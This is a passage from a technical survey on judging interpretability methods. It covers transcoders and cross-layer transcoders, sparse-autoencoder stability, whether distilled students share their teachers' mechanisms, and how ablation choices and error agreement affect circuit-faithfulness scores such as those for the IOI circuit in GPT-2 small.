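In the example, this penalty is 6, one for each incorrect dependence, even though the reconstruction error is 0. Computing full Jacobians for a large network would take a great deal of computation. But the average of ‖J_layer v − J_transcoder v‖² over random directions *v* equals the penalty up to a constant factor, and estimating it takes little computation. Adding the penalty removed the memorising feature in Olah's experiment, although some of the remaining features were slightly off.

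Olah presents the method as preliminary and describes two problems. First, a transcoder can artificially improve its Jacobian match by creating features that have large weights but are barely active, which reduces sparsity only slightly. Second, a perfect match may be undesirable, because the network's Jacobian can include effects that a good explanation should leave out. For example, if a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, its Jacobian will include small effects of those other features.

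Sparsity also prevents a perfect match. A transcoder with 40 active features can respond to at most 40 independent directions of change. If a layer responded equally to 1,000 directions, the highest possible cosine similarity between its Jacobian and the transcoder's would be √(40/1,000), or 0.2. Real layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others, so the maximum is higher, but still below 1.

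Shabalin and Piotrowski found that this similarity was about 0.3 in the language model Gemma 3 4B. The better comparison for that figure is a sparse version of the layer that keeps only its most active neurons. This sparse version did at least as well as the transcoder in the later layers.

Most of the match came from transcoder features that were close copies of single neurons, with encoder and decoder directions that nearly matched the neuron's. These *neuron features* alone had a similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's Jacobian, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of neuron features involved in addition reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

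The other features may still describe something real, such as the two-word phrases. But they contributed little to the transcoder's account of how the layer responds to small changes, and that account is the reason to use a transcoder instead of a sparse autoencoder. A Jacobian covers only small changes, however, and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test how faithful the transcoders were under larger interventions.

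Sparse autoencoders are not necessarily a safer choice than transcoders. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared the two methods on a small language model designed to have known features. Exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active at a time, and most of the neurons are easy to interpret. They trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, each with the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. The average similarity between a neuron's output direction and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder.

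The transcoder had an advantage in this test because its form could match the layer exactly. But it also did better with other sparsity rules and with 4 or 16 active features, where its form differed from the layer's. Having to predict the output from the input seems to rule out some convenient but false features, but not all of them, since the transcoder's average similarity was well below 1 even though its reconstruction error was only 1%.

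### A transcoder that skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder's features can write to the outputs of their own layer and all later ones. Several layers sometimes build up the same feature together, and this design avoids repeating it at every layer, as an ordinary set of transcoders would. But the design gives up some of the protection that comes from matching the network layer by layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows that a cross-layer transcoder can represent a multi-step computation as a single step.

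The paper's toy network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1, and the same holds for *c* and *d* with *g* and *h*. The second layer combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1).

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

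The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs. It used eight features, all reading the original inputs. Four features each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the correct values for both layers. The other four activated when one of the pairs matched, and cancelled the corresponding outputs. No second-layer feature was active on any input, so the transcoder had replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. A set of ordinary per-layer transcoders was equally accurate but kept the second step.

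An intervention distinguishes the lookup from the network. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), *e* and *g* are both 1, so *i* is 1. If we force *e* to 0 after the first layer, the network computes *i* as ReLU(0 + 1 − 1), which is 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, no active feature takes *e* as input, so *i* stays at 1.

The sparsity penalty favours the lookup over keeping the network's real intermediate step, because a feature that is already active can write to another layer with little or no added penalty. If the penalty counts active features, the extra output adds nothing. Some versions also penalise the length of what a feature writes, but they measure the outputs to all layers as one long vector. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The combined length is √2, or about 1.4, while the lengths for two separate features, each writing to one layer, would add up to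 2. Over *N* layers, the totals are √N and N.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders trained together on the same data had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the attribution for the model's top prediction went to features in the first two layers in cross-layer circuits, but it was spread fairly evenly across layers with ordinary transcoders. We would expect both patterns if early features were skipping later steps.

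The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". With ordinary transcoders, general features for lists of present-tense verbs worked together with features for words about selling. The cross-layer circuit looked like simple memorisation, with direct links from the earliest layers. When the researchers weakened the verb features, the model wrote "selling" instead of "sell". Weakening them had a similar effect on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the verb features can influence the answer, but the researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer circuit.

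Critics object that the toy network has only 16 possible inputs and that a lookup table may be impractical for a real model. They add that the licence example might show only that one transcoder missed one feature. The researchers reply that the penalty makes such omissions systematic, but acknowledge they cannot be sure which account of Gemma is correct. Their comparison also used dictionaries from different developers, so the cross-layer design may not explain the whole difference. The earlier question of whether a skipped step matters if the predictions are right also applies here.

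Shabalin and Piotrowski add preliminary evidence from two other cross-layer transcoders. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but we also wouldn't expect a feature to resemble one neuron if several layers really built it together.

A more direct test is to block the path between two layers in the network itself. If the layers merely reinforce the same feature, the behaviour should largely survive. If the later layer needs a result from the earlier one, the behaviour should fail, and an explanation that omits that step is wrong. Researchers have also suggested penalizing a feature separately for each layer it writes to. In one informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this barely changed how unevenly the active features were spread.

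### When the outputs are close but the answers are worse

The usual scores can disagree even as measures of how well a dictionary preserves a model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a sparse replacement from Gemma's own neurons by keeping the most active ones and fitting a linear correction to their combined output. They compared its output distribution with the original model's using the *KL divergence*, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ. By this measure, the neurons came closer to the original model than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's output less accurately. Some of what the transcoders reconstructed evidently had little effect on the model's predictions.

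A small average KL divergence can hide worse performance on a particular task. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained three pairs of sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 small. One of each pair used the ordinary reconstruction loss, and the other added a penalty when linear probes fitted to its reconstructions made different predictions from probes fitted to the original activations. The penalty preserved more of the information that probes could read, without worsening reconstruction.

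On ordinary web text, splicing in the modified autoencoders gave a KL divergence 1% to 2.6% lower than with the standard ones, so by that measure they were slightly more faithful. But on 2,048 indirect-object prompts, the model's accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower with the modified autoencoders, or about 18 to 49 more wrong answers. The model's lead for the correct name was also further from its original value in all three pairs, so the modified autoencoders matched the original model less closely on these prompts.

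The two tests used different prompts and different measures, so the result does not show which difference was responsible. Either way, an average over web text gives little weight to any single task. A researcher who plans to explain indirect-object identification with a dictionary should therefore splice it into the model, run indirect-object prompts, and compare the answer on each prompt with the original model's.

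### Similar scores with different features

If features are real units of a network, a second dictionary trained in the same way should find most of them again. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by comparing dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million. Dictionaries trained on small amounts of data were already close to the reference on loss recovered and sparse probing, and more data did not reliably improve results on several other measures.

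The researchers paired each feature with one in the reference dictionary, first by encoder direction and then by decoder direction. They counted a feature as having a *counterpart* if it had the same partner both times, and as *shared* if both cosine similarities were also above 0.7. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B.

| Design | Training activations | Have a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
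| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

A feature can have a counterpart in another dictionary without the two representing the same thing. In one pair with moderate similarity, automated descriptions linked one feature to medical topics such as cancer and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both features responded to comparative words, such as those before "than". In two of the three example pairs, the features also had the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the dictionaries started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from that shared start.

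Changing only the random starting weights also produces different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and counted the features that appeared in both, again with a threshold of 0.7. The number of shared features rose from 9,800 (roughly 30%) with about 32,000 features per transcoder to only 22,000 (about 2%) with about a million. At most sizes, more than half of the shared features were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately, so the largest transcoders yielded few more stable features than the neurons themselves would have.

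A feature that disappears on retraining is a poor basis for a claim about the network, but it isn't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that unstable features tend to lie in low-dimensional subspaces that recur between runs. When a feature lies in such a subspace, a researcher can make claims about the subspace but not about one direction within it, because several sets of directions can describe the same subspace.

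Finding the same feature in a second dictionary does not prove that the network uses it, because two dictionaries trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In Olah's example, a repeated item in the training data causes the memorising feature, so retraining on that data with new random weights could well produce it again. Changing the first number in the repeated item from 1 to 0.9 would still show that the feature is wrong.

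## Judging a distilled student

Unlike a transcoder, which must at least reproduce the output of the layer it replaces, a distilled student usually has to reproduce only the teacher's final output. Any resemblance between the student's mechanism and the teacher's is therefore a by-product of training.

### The distillation loss

A student's training loss combines two errors:

loss = α × (error against the correct labels) + (1 − α) × (mismatch with the teacher).

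The weight α can be 0, in which case the student learns from the teacher alone. The mismatch for one input is

−τ² × Σ pⱼ log qⱼ,

where pⱼ and qⱼ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to answer *j*. It is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Both sets come from the models' raw scores divided by τ, the *temperature*. If a teacher's raw scores for three answers are 4, 2 and 0, its probabilities are 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at a temperature of 1, but 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6% at a temperature of 4. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the answers it does not choose.

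Training minimises this loss on a finite set of inputs, which may not determine what the student does on other inputs. For example, if the running-bit parity program is the teacher and the training set contains all sixteen four-bit strings, the table program achieves the lowest possible loss but fails on five-bit strings. The trained student may also fail to match the teacher even on the training set.

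### An explanation or a cheaper model

Most distilled students are used only as cheaper models. A company that replaces a large model with a small one needs good answers at low cost, and it doesn't matter how the small model produces them. The student needs to share the teacher's mechanism only when someone uses it to explain how the teacher works. For example, a researcher might distil a diagnostic network into a short list of rules and claim that the network follows those rules, or find a circuit in a small student and claim that the large teacher has it too.

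A cheaper student may still need to match more than the teacher's accuracy. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues that a student can keep the teacher's score and lose what made the teacher reliable, such as well-judged confidence or a tendency to decline questions it cannot answer. Wang cites a study of distilled code models that found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy did not reveal. A student with a different mechanism could still meet these requirements, because they concern only behaviour.

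### Students that beat their teachers or disagree with them

In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained students with the same architecture as their teachers, and the students did better than the teachers on image recognition and language modelling. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) reports, however, that averaging the predictions of a teacher and its successive students gave worse results than averaging networks trained independently. That would follow if successive students share more errors than independently trained networks do, since averaging cancels only errors that differ.

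Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues point out in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that a student that is more accurate than its teacher has failed to copy it. They measured how often students and teachers gave the same answer, and added a control because accurate models often agree even if neither learned from the other. The control was another student, trained in the same way by a different teacher. A student's agreement with its own teacher is evidence of copying only if it is higher than the control's agreement with that teacher.

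When Stanton and colleagues distilled a small network for recognising handwritten digits into a student with the same architecture, the student matched its teacher as expected, agreeing on over 99% of test images when given enough training images. They also distilled ResNet-56, a larger network, on CIFAR-100, a dataset of images in 100 categories. There, agreement on test images stayed below 80% even with 50,000 synthetic images added to the training set. With few added images, the student was more accurate than its teacher. As more were added, agreement rose and the student's accuracy fell towards the teacher's.

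When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training method reached 86% agreement. The control students often did nearly as well, so most of that agreement reflects competence at the task.

The students failed to match their teachers even on the images used for distillation, so too little data was not the main cause of the disagreement. One student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on only 60% of its training images when those images were heavily altered. A smaller network, ResNet-20, reached 79% agreement after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. In each case, the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training did not find that solution unless it started nearby. Students that started from a mixture with 37.5% of the teacher's trained weights reached nearly 100% agreement, while those that started with 25% or less remained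 far from it.

Starting a student from the teacher's *untrained* weights made their activations slightly more similar, but agreement on test images stayed at 77%.

### Whether better students agree more

Two studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether students that agree more with their teachers also perform better. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found weak or negative correlations in language models. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) found a strong positive correlation in image networks that learned from teachers of the same architecture.

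| | Ramesh and colleagues | Lanzillotta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Pretrained language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters | Image networks with up to 26 million parameters |
| Teachers | Larger language models | Networks with the student's architecture |
| What varied most | Model sizes and distillation method | Amount of training data |
| Agreement | Same final answer | Same image category |
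| Performance | Score on each reasoning task | Gain in accuracy over a student trained on labels |

In the language models, the correlation was negative on all six mathematics tasks, from −0.09 to −0.63, and statistically significant on two. On eight commonsense tasks it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant. The meaning of "performance" is not entirely clear. In a related analysis, Ramesh and colleagues report a correlation of −0.66 between performance and student size, and interpret it to mean that smaller students gain more from distillation. If "performance" in the agreement analysis also means improvement, the correlations mix students with very different room to improve.

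Overlap in wording between the students' and teachers' written reasoning had almost no relation to performance in mathematics, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01. This is limited evidence about mechanism, because written reasoning may not describe a model's internal steps.

Lanzillotta and colleagues trained pairs of students on the same fraction of the teacher's data, one from labels and one from the teacher's outputs. On CIFAR-100, with a tenth of the data, the student trained on labels was 35.4% accurate, and the distilled student's accuracy was 25.5 percentage points higher. With all the data, the student trained on labels was 74.4% accurate, and the distilled student's advantage was only 2.1 points. Larger gains in accuracy tended to accompany larger increases in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%.

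Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The teacher was trained on labels with all the data, so it was about 74% accurate. A student with 35.4% accuracy can agree with it on at most 61% of images, while one with 60.9% accuracy can agree on up to 86%. Large gains in accuracy therefore allow large gains in agreement, even if the student copies none of the teacher's peculiarities. A control student with a different teacher would separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of copying, but a student trained on labels does not.

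The two results are compatible. When data are scarce, the teacher's outputs supply much of the information the student needs, so accuracy and agreement rise together. But a student that can already do the task may become more accurate by departing from the teacher's outputs. Accuracy cannot replace a direct measurement of agreement in either setting.

Distillation sometimes also brings a student's internal states closer to the teacher's. In image networks, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distilled students' features were more similar to the teacher's than those of students trained on labels, especially when data were scarce. In language models, the distilled students' features were often less similar to the teacher's than those of label-trained students.

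### Which mistakes a student inherits

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, traced students' mistakes to individual inputs. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. A tagger has to quickly pick out the jets that come from top quarks, so the student here is only meant to need less compute. The researchers distilled six teachers into five small students and also trained each student without a teacher. They set every tagger to accept half of the top-quark jets, then counted the background jets it wrongly accepted.

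The table shows the results for a plain transformer and the strongest teacher.

| Background jets the student wrongly accepts | Trained without a teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Jets the teacher correctly rejects | 303 | 100 |
| Jets the teacher also accepts | 211 | 235 |
| Total | 514 | 335 |

The teacher wrongly accepts about one in 644 of roughly 200,000 background jets, or about 310. Distillation removed about 200 student mistakes that the teacher does not make and added 24 that it does, and all 30 teacher-student pairs showed the same pattern. The share of the teacher's mistakes that the student repeats therefore rose from about 68% to 76%. Since a student that had never seen the teacher's outputs already repeated two-thirds of the teacher's mistakes, shared mistakes alone do not show that a student learned from its teacher.

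The additional mistakes came from each student's own teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept the jet if its own teacher had.

Distillation hurt students' performance on the hardest top-quark jets. Agarwal and colleagues sorted these jets into ten equal groups by the probability the teacher gave to the right answer. In the lowest group, the teacher misclassified about half of the jets as background. Students trained without a teacher did better than the teacher on this group, while distilled students tended to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

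After distillation, the plain transformer made almost the same predictions in every group as a student with the symmetries of relativity built into its architecture. Both students learned from the same teacher, which can explain the similarity, so it is little evidence that they compute their answers in the same way.

### What changes inside the student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the internals of GPT-2 small and DistilGPT2, a student with half as many layers. In their main task, the models continued a sequence of numbers scattered through short sentences, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They ablated one component at a time and kept those whose removal reduced the right number's lead in the model's output by at least 20%.

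The student had dropped some of the teacher's components. It had no counterpart to an attention head that mainly encoded the previous number in the sequence, or to a layer that made the teacher more likely to repeat the last number, a harmful tendency on this task. Other functions had merged. The teacher computed the next number in two layers, and one layer in the student resembled both, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69.

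The student kept three important heads but depended on them far more.

| Ablated head | Change in GPT-2's lead | Change in DistilGPT2's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Detects the numbers | −33% | −88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | −42% | −73% |
| Helps find the next number | −35% | −78% |

Ablating one component caused an average drop of 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, averaged across all components. The drop was also larger in the student for a pair of BERT models (6.3% and 16.9%) and a pair of Llama models (0.8% and 2.2%). Each student had half its teacher's layers, so spreading the same work over fewer components would roughly double the average drop, but the observed increases were 2.6-fold to 4-fold. Haskins and Adams conclude that distilled students have fewer backup components. They also expect the students to be less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, but ablation does not test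 that.

Similar activations are not enough to show that a student uses its teacher's mechanism. In one pair of layers in the BERT models, the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.93, yet ablating the layer removed 77% of the teacher's lead and only 5% of the student's.

To automate such comparisons, Haskins and Adams propose an alignment score. A component's *influence* is the fall in the lead when it is ablated, divided by the largest such fall in the same model. Each teacher component is paired with the student component whose activations are most similar, and the score is

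alignment = average of similarity × (1 − |teacher's influence − student's influence|).

The score detects severe damage, since it fell as the researchers added noise to the student's activations. But it gives every teacher component the same weight, and most components have little influence on a given task. Suppose a teacher has 100 components, of which only five matter, each with an influence of 1. The student's counterparts of those five have no influence, so they contribute nothing to the score. The other 95 have no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, so the score is still 0.90.

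This weakness may explain a puzzling result. DistilGPT2 cannot do the indirect-object task (its lead is −0.29, compared with 3.26 for GPT-2), yet the pair scored 0.92. Haskins and Adams take the mismatch between scores and performance gaps as evidence that performance is a poor guide to internal alignment. The mismatch could equally mean that the score is insensitive to the components that matter. Measuring influence relative to each model's own maximum also hides the student's heavier dependence on single components.

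The highest scores, about 0.98, came from the Llama pair. The student in that pair began as a subset of the teacher's layers, so some of the similarity was there before distillation.

### Training the student to match under interventions

Ordinary distillation puts no direct constraint on how a student responds to changes in its internal states. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) adds one by including interchange interventions in training. The researcher decides which groups of neurons in the student correspond to which groups in the teacher. Each training step swaps activations in the matched groups of both models, compares the models' outputs, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce both the difference and the usual distillation losses.

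If the teacher is the running-bit parity program, a student that has learned a table could answer both the base and the donor correctly. It could still be penalised, because changing its corresponding state would not have the same effect as swapping the running bit.

When researchers search a finished network for an algorithm, a flexible search can find a mapping that performs the computation itself. This method avoids that problem by fixing the correspondence and training the student to fit it. This helps with explanation because the student's internal states are trained to play the same causal roles as the teacher's. To check that the training succeeded, researchers have to test swaps on new inputs, because a student can fit the training swaps without matching the teacher on others. Better task scores would not show that it had succeeded. Even a perfect result on the swaps would show only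 that the corresponding states have the same effects, and researchers would still have to find out what those states represent.

### Checks for a student offered as an explanation

Each check below needs a comparison, since a competent student will resemble its teacher to some extent however it works.

| Check | Compare with | What a poor result means |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on new inputs, reported separately for the teacher's right and wrong answers | A student trained in the same way by a different teacher | The agreement may reflect only competence at the task |
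| Agreement on the distillation data | A perfect copy, at 100% | Training did not reproduce the teacher even where it had the teacher's outputs |
| Changes in answers after edits to the input | A student trained on labels alone | Distillation has not brought the student closer to the teacher in what it relies on |
| Matching swaps inside both models, at sites chosen beforehand | A student distilled from outputs alone | The proposed states have not been shown to correspond |

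The final check is to use a mechanism found in the student to predict how a specific intervention will affect the teacher, then carry out that intervention. For example, the student finds the next number in a single layer, which suggests that ablating one layer of the teacher, GPT-2, would stop it from continuing the sequence. But GPT-2 appears to spread this computation over two layers, so it might still continue the sequence after only one is ablated. If the prediction fails, the explanation is wrong about the teacher at that level of detail, however often the two models agree.

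## Judging a circuit

Unlike a distilled student, a circuit has no trained weights of its own, so its success cannot come from separate training. It can still omit components that affect the model's answers. Whether a test reveals the omission depends on what replaces those components and which answers the researcher compares.

### Finding and running a circuit

The search for a circuit starts with a task, which consists of prompts, a right answer to each, and a measure of success. Most methods also need a corrupted version of each prompt, with the same form but a different answer. For subject–verb agreement, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* pairs "The keys on the cabinet" with "The key on the cabinet". It measures success as the probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus the probability of verbs that do not.

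Researchers then score the model's components, or the connections that carry one component's output to another. The direct method is to run the model on the original prompt, replace one connection's value with its value on the corrupted prompt, and record how much the measure changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so testing them all is slow, and larger models have far more. EAP-IG estimates all the effects together from gradients. It averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and original inputs, because the gradient at the original input can be zero even for a connection that matters. ACDC, another common method, tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the output distribution changes by less than a set threshold.

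To run the finished circuit, researchers run the whole model on the original prompt but ablate everything outside the circuit. The input to each component *v* becomes

input to v = Σ [k × (u's output on this run) + (1 − k) × (u's output on the corrupted prompt)],

where the sum covers every component *u* that feeds into *v*, and *k* is 1 if the circuit includes that connection and 0 if it does not. With every connection included, this is the full model on the original prompt. With none, it is the full model on the corrupted prompt.

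This formula uses resample ablation, one of several rules in use.

| Ablation rule | What replaces a component's activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros |
| Mean | Its average over a set of reference prompts |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt, usually the corrupted one |
| Optimal | A constant fitted to disturb the model's output as little as possible |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary ablation value, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component. Mean and resample ablation keep the model closer to its normal states, but they also keep any information that all the reference prompts share.

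### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known circuit is for indirect object identification (IOI), where "Mary" should follow "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed that GPT-2 small finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. They assigned these steps to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

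- *Duplicate-token* and *induction* heads act at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where. Two *previous-token* heads supply information that the induction heads need.
- *Subject-inhibition* heads pass this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John".
- *Name movers* attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its score.
- *Negative name movers* lower the score of the name they attend to.
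- *Backup name movers* take over if the ordinary name movers stop working.

With mean ablation over prompts containing three different names, this circuit had a lead of 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56. Wang and colleagues still tested whether the circuit was complete by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the model and comparing the leads that remained. The leads stayed close when they removed random heads or a whole class of heads, but differed by up to 3.09 when they searched for the most damaging sets to remove.

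Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit predicted a new kind of error. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause mistakes. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives the milk, the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. They admit that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit, but the result supports their claim that the model relies on repetition.

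### One circuit, many scores

Faithfulness scores for the same 26 heads vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report a ratio of 0.96 with mean ablation and 0.64 with resample ablation, and O'Neill and Bui's figures give about 1.08. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, systematically varied the procedure and obtained scores for the IOI circuit from below 0% to above 100%. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and averaging over more reference prompts raised the score.

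The score also depended on whether Miller and colleagues ablated whole heads or individual connections. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections the circuit uses, but tested it by keeping the heads with all their connections. When Miller and colleagues kept only those specified connections, at the specified positions in the text, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this the closest test of the original hypothesis, so the result counts against the circuit as specified. Scores also varied widely between prompts, so the average partly reflects overshoots and undershoots that cancel out.

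Resample ablation can supply a wrong answer. In one task, a model names an athlete's sport from three options. When every component was ablated to its mean, accuracy was about 33%, as expected from guessing. With resample ablation it was 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, and the model gave that athlete's sport.

Miller and colleagues also tested the rules on a tiny network that they could check exactly because its weights were compiled from a program. The network calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only character positions, which are the same for every input. The circuit must include this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but can omit it under resample ablation, which preserves that information. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit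 as the correct answer and concluded that three search methods, all based on resample ablation, recovered it imperfectly. Versions of all three methods that ablated connections did recover the resample-ablation circuit perfectly.

The ablation rule therefore helps define the task a circuit is tested on. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to work out that a name comes next and to choose the right one. With mean ablation over similar sentences, the averaged activations already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Both rules are valid, but a circuit's score can't be interpreted without knowing which was used.

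### What statistical tests add

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) replaced the single score with three strict tests. They applied the tests to two circuits compiled into small networks and four that researchers had found in trained networks. Both compiled circuits passed all three.

| Test | What the circuit must satisfy | Circuits from trained networks that passed |
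|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the model outscore each other about equally often | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores are unrelated to the full model's | Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) |
| Minimality | No connection is as dispensable as one added at random | Induction and docstring (completing Python documentation) |

The IOI circuit failed all three tests, as did a circuit for choosing a later year. But Shi and colleagues ran looser tests, in which both circuits did much better than chance. The IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, and removing it did more damage than removing equally large random sets of connections from the rest of the model. About 20% of its connections could be removed without reducing its faithfulness.

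Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it seems. A circuit passes unless the data contradict it, so a small test set makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also counts how often one system outscores the other, not by how much, so large differences in both directions could cancel out.

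*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) explains that faithfulness, measured by running a circuit alone, shows how much performance the circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. Removing the circuit tests that dependence. The paper's removal measure, *kill*, is 1 when ablating the circuit has the same effect as ablating every component under study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar measure, completeness, for which the best value is 0. Removal can also mislead. Shi and colleagues found that, with resample ablation, ablating the whole model did less damage on IOI than ablating only the circuit.

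### Right answers kept, errors lost

None of these tests treats the model's errors separately. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100,000 IOI prompts and took the name with the higher score as its answer. The model chose the wrong name on 884 of them. They ran each circuit on those 884 prompts and on 10,000 that the model got right. The table gives the results with mean ablation.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness ratio | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
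|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

(Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep by training a gate on each one. Its figures are averages over three runs.)

An overall agreement rate would hide the problem. The model errs on 0.88% of prompts, so for the hand-built circuit

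overall agreement = 0.9912 × 99.5% + 0.0088 × 15.2% ≈ 98.8%.

A surrogate that always gave the right name would agree with the model on 99.1% of prompts, slightly more than the circuit does, but would reproduce none of the model's errors. Choosing between the two names at random would reproduce half of those errors on average, more than any of these circuits does.

The EAP-IG circuit did best, but it keeps a fifth of the model's connections. With resample ablation, the circuits' agreement with the model rose to between 17.6% and 51.4% on its errors and fell to between 91.2% and 97.8% on its correct answers. The Edge Pruning circuit reproduced only 17.6% of the errors under this ablation, even though its faithfulness ratio was 1.002, very close to the ideal of 1.

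All three automated searches looked for circuits that matched the model's output distribution rather than the right answers, including on prompts the model got wrong. But only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts were errors, so a circuit could match the model well on average without reproducing its errors. The scarcity of errors cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared on multiple-choice science questions, where errors were common. Gemma-2 2B got 38% of the search examples wrong on the harder set of questions. A circuit with 1% of its connections reproduced 80.3% of its right answers on new questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

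What counts as an error depends on the list of candidate answers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small is only 79.7% accurate on IOI. The figure is probably this low because the paper scores the model's next word against the whole vocabulary. Under that rule, many errors would be words that are neither of the two names, and a circuit that chose between the names would not explain them.

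### Exceptions and attempted remedies

The gap does not appear in the docstring task, where a four-layer network has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation from 14 candidates. The network got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong, so we can measure error agreement much more precisely than on IOI.

| Docstring circuit | Ablation | Faithfulness ratio | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
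|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | Mean | 1.02 | 77.1% | 35.8% |
| Hand-built | Resample | 0.77 | 47.2% | 38.9% |
| EAP-IG | Mean | 0.65 | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| EAP-IG | Optimal | 1.04 | 89.9% | 60.0% |

Changing the ablation rule shrank the hand-built circuit's gap from 41 points to 8, but mainly because the circuit got much worse at reproducing right answers. The EAP-IG circuit with mean ablation reproduced errors slightly better than right answers, and its 69.4% is far above random guessing among 14 names. But its faithfulness ratio was the lowest of all the docstring results, so anyone choosing a circuit by that ratio would have rejected it.

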